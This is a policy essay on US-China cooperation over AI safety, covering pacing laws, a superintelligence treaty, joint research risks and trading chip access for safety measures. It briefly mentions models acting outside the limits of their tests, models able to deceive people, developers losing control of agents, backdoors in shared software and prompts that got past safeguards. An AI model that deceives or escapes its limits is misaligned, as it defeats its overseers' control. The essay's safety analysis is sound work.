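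But winning the AI race would not protect a country from its own AI systems. The German Marshall Fund lists incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests. Even the Trump administration reviews powerful models before release, so it does not rely on winning alone.

The fear that China would exploit talks is more reasonable, but Washington would also learn from them, as former American officials told Chow. Some Republicans want more than an exchange of views. Senator James Lankford told Semafor that the two countries should discuss limits so that there is "some kind of international agreement".

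### Slowing down together

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing AI development would be useful now, although it would not have been in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Today's models can, and Amodei thinks one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments if compliance can be verified.

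*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines an American law that would include "speed limits", such as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Most of this would be parallel action, because the law would bind American companies whatever China did. But the United States could keep it up only for a while without losing its lead. Suppose it is eight months ahead and waits three months between generations of models, while China does not wait at all. Two waits would use up six months of the lead, and a third would put China ahead. The lead might last longer, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would slow down too. Amodei also wants to protect the lead by keeping China short of chips, the part of the plan Beijing is least likely to accept.

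*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much stricter treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training projects and restrict dangerous research, while people could keep using the AI they already have. If superintelligence could cause human extinction, it hardly matters which country builds it, and better testing in both countries might not be enough.

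Supporters of such a treaty see signs that China might agree. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute in California, draws on official statements such as Xi's speech in Shanghai in July and one by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos in 2025. But a government that planned to cheat could give the same speeches. Limits on training are also getting harder to check as developers need less computing power.

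Calling the treaty infeasible only partly answers its supporters. If they are right about the danger, easier measures would fail too, and the governments would have to find a way to make the treaty work. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how likely extinction is, which negotiators cannot settle.

### What can rivals share safely?

Even a modest exchange could help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which joint research on AI safety could go wrong:

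- It could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the country that is behind to catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To work out how badly an AI attack could damage the electricity grid, for example, American experts might have to explain how the grid works.
- It could give one side a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

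They then apply these dangers to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used | Learning about the other side's hardware, or hiding a backdoor | Better |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Steering the rules to favor one's own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | Building a computer cluster for safety research | Using it to develop stronger AI | Worse |
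| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Learning how to get more out of a model | Worse |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it mostly confirms what the developer already knows. Protocols are fairly safe to develop together because they set out knowledge that both sides have. For example, two governments can agree on when to report an incident without seeing each other's models.

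A computer cluster, by contrast, can run almost anything. Tests are risky because testers have to get a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it is. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, is useful in a test, but it has also made models better at many ordinary tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives developers a score to aim for.

This complicates the proposals by Sheehan and by MacCarthy and Schonander to begin with ways to test for dangerous abilities. Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing if the details are too risky. Bucknall and colleagues also think rivals could evaluate the systems that monitor and control AI agents fairly safely. That looks like the best place to start, because it deals directly with loss of control and reveals little about how to make a model stronger.

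Bucknall and colleagues ranked only the risks of working together and did not try to measure the benefits, so a low-risk topic might not be a useful one. For example, a shared definition of an AI incident is easy to write but could prevent very little by itself.

Whether to share the technique in Sheehan's example, which makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, depends on how much harm the safety gain prevents and how much the capability gain causes. Suppose a Chinese model has a 4 percent chance of causing an accident that would do 100 units of harm to the United States. The expected harm is 4 units, so reducing it by a quarter prevents 1 unit. If the extra capability causes 0.6 units of harm to the United States by strengthening a rival, sharing the technique is worthwhile. But if the chance of an accident was only 1 percent to begin with, sharing prevents 0.25 units of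 harm and still causes 0.6.

A small improvement in reliability can also matter a great deal. An AI agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will complete a 50-step cyberattack without a mistake about 22 percent of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will succeed about 61 percent of the time, almost three times as often.

China could also keep the capability and remove the safeguard, perhaps in a military version of the model. A 50 percent chance of this would reduce the expected saving in the first example from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the cost of 0.6.

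Chan's proposal to share information about attempted misuse involves a similar choice. A prompt that got past an American model's safeguards would help Chinese companies block similar prompts, but Chinese hackers could also use it against the American model. The American company could fix the weakness before sharing the prompt.

### Should chip controls be part of a bargain?

Beijing most wants access to American chips, so Washington could try to trade that access for safety measures. Many American experts oppose this. Sheehan argues that progress on safety requires a real and lasting wish to solve the problem, and that a "half-hearted concession" would not work. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, Sheehan would walk away. Scott Singer, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), would reject any "chips for safety" deal, as the United States did in 2024. Thorbecke, in a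 column carried by Jewish World Review, writes that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips".

Sheehan's argument applies much better to measures that can be carried out carelessly, such as safety testing, than to those that can't. A company that doesn't care about safety can test its model badly and report that everything is fine. A commitment not to publish a model leaves no such room, because the company either publishes it or doesn't. An unwilling government can also declare its data centers or make DNA suppliers screen their customers, and outsiders can check whether it did.

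A better objection is that the United States can't take back a chip after selling it, while China could drop its new safety rules a year later. Washington could reduce this risk by approving chips in small batches and stopping if China broke its promise. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the November rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, so the administration could adjust access case by case. Rented computing power would suit such a deal even better, because the owner of a data center can cut off a customer immediately.

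The trade also has to leave both countries better off. In the earlier example of a dangerous open model, the United States gained 3 if China withheld it. If American officials think the United States would lose 4 by supplying the chips needed to satisfy Beijing, because the Chinese military might use them, they have no reason to agree.

Supporters of bargaining doubt that China will slow down without getting something in return. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal in which both countries slow down. Washington could then ease chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint.

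Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that export controls have slowed China but only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI. If so, the controls will lose value as a bargaining tool, and Washington should bargain with them before that happens. Brundage and Werner want the two countries to keep competing while making a deal that each can verify, probably by tracking computing power.

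Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion. It describes two scenarios for 2028, one where tighter controls have given democracies a commanding lead and one where looser controls have let China compete near the frontier. Anthropic's products compete with Chinese ones, so it would also gain commercially from tighter controls. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a middle position, in which the United States sells some chips but keeps an advantage in total computing power.

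Washington already bargains with access to chips, though apparently not for safety. In July 2025 Lutnick linked renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 to a deal on rare-earth magnets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse license applications for the stronger H200 and began reviewing them case by case. On 20 November Trump said the United States wanted China to get only older chips, while also discussing a "very comprehensive deal" with Beijing, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026).

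People who want to keep chips out of safety talks should explain why Washington may trade chips for magnets but not for limits on dangerous models. One reasonable answer is that if Beijing expects chips in return for each safety measure, it has a reason to delay measures it would otherwise have taken. Washington could avoid much of this problem by offering chips only for steps that clearly burden China more than they protect it.

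Chinese experts are less inclined to separate the subjects. The analysts at Fudan University begin their discussion of the Beijing summit's AI agenda with export controls. But Washington might not get much restraint in return for the chips it is offering. Lawfare reports that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying H200s so that they would buy Chinese chips instead. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, although Bessent said in November that they had ordered few. Sales of the licensed chips were still stalled in September, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. To get real restraint, Washington would probably have to offer newer chips or the machines that make them, which it is least willing to sell.

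Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining with the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. That middle course could be the worst basis for a safety deal, because Beijing would have neither a clear offer nor a credible threat to respond to.

Giving China better chips in return for a general promise to be safer would be a bad trade for the United States, but a narrower trade could make sense. Washington might let Chinese companies rent a fixed amount of computing power each month as long as Beijing blocked the publication of models that failed an agreed test. Either side could end the arrangement within weeks, and a breach would be easy to see. Neither government has publicly proposed anything like this.

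### Does parallel action lead to cooperation?

Supporters of small steps often expect bigger ones to follow. Xiao argues that technical exchanges let experts get to know each other and gradually build enough trust for the two countries to manage shared risks. But officials change jobs, and a friendly working group can't do much if the countries' leaders are quarrelling.

Parallel action could help more by creating institutions that a later agreement would need. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither country has a body with clear authority to assess frontier AI. In China, at least eight bodies, including ministries, agencies and the armed forces, have a stake in the subject. Washington and Beijing can't enforce a common limit on dangerous models if neither has an office that can decide when a model exceeds it. Each would benefit from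 such an office even without an agreement.

The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It describes this kind of preparation as creating "option value". Neither country would have to promise restraint yet, but both could act faster if they later decided to.

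The evidence that small steps grow into bigger ones is mixed. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent dialogue based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They find that such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some value in taking part. But China canceled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In more than 25 years, the meetings have not led to limits on either navy.

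AI diplomacy has a shorter record. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came six months after the Geneva talks, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the talks with producing it. But if MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each government already supported the policy, the talks produced little more than an announcement. Eighteen months then passed before the presidents agreed to hold another official dialogue.

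Small steps might also make bigger ones less likely. Leaders can point to a dialogue as proof that they are addressing the problem, which gives the public less reason to demand more. Something similar happened after 1963, when the Limited Test Ban Treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground. Fear of fallout faded, and the two countries kept testing for decades. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

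Better safeguards at home could weaken the case for restraint in another way. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries need more trust in each other to hold back when they have less to fear from a race. If better testing reduced the shared cost of racing from 6 to 4 in the earlier example, the confidence each country needs would rise from 40 to 60 percent. At a cost of 2, racing would be worth the risk no matter how much the countries trusted each other.

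That isn't a good reason to avoid safeguards, because the two countries are already racing and a safer race would be an improvement. The effect would be harmful mainly if leaders overestimated how well the safeguards worked and passed up an agreement they needed.

Parallel action will probably lead to cooperation only if the governments choose measures that a later agreement could use. A national register of large data centers would help to check a limit on training, while labels on AI-generated pictures would not. Each government could also want a register for its own planning and security. If the two countries are to adapt quickly when parallel action fails, as Sheehan expects, they should start putting such measures in place now.

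### Which risks need more than parallel action?

The table below matches each risk with the least demanding arrangement that could plausibly deal with it.

| Risk | Least demanding arrangement | Why less would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal a closed model | Parallel action | Each country already has good reason to protect its own models |
| A developer loses control of its agents during a test | Parallel action, with an exchange of monitoring methods | One country may find a weakness that the other has missed |
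| An AI accident looks like an attack | Incident channel | The victim may not be able to tell the difference |
| AI makes the decision to use nuclear weapons | Parallel declarations | Each side may otherwise suspect the other of automating |
| A terrorist orders dangerous DNA | Reciprocal screening and warnings about suspicious buyers | A buyer refused in one country can order from the other |
| Criminals misuse an open model | Reciprocal promise to withhold models that fail an agreed test | The publisher gets the users, while other countries share the harm |
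| Armies remove human control to react faster | Reciprocal limits, with whatever checks are possible | Each fears that the other will be quicker |
| Developers take dangerous risks to stay ahead | Verified agreement on pace | Each needs to know that the other has slowed down |
| A third country overtakes both while they hold back | Joint pressure on other countries, alongside a verified agreement | Neither can safely hold back if others don't |

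Addressing the first four risks requires little or no trust, and the two governments have started on all of them. Most of the remaining work is practical, such as deciding what counts as an incident and who answers the message.

DNA screening would be the easiest thing to promise next, because it is easy to check and doesn't affect which country leads in AI. A promise to withhold dangerous open models would protect people more directly, but Beijing would probably ask for something in return.

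The risk that developers will cut corners to stay ahead is much harder to deal with. If each government is afraid enough of losing control of its own AI, it will slow down for its own sake. If it is more afraid of its rival, a dialogue and an incident channel will not change that, and only an agreement that both governments can verify is likely to help.
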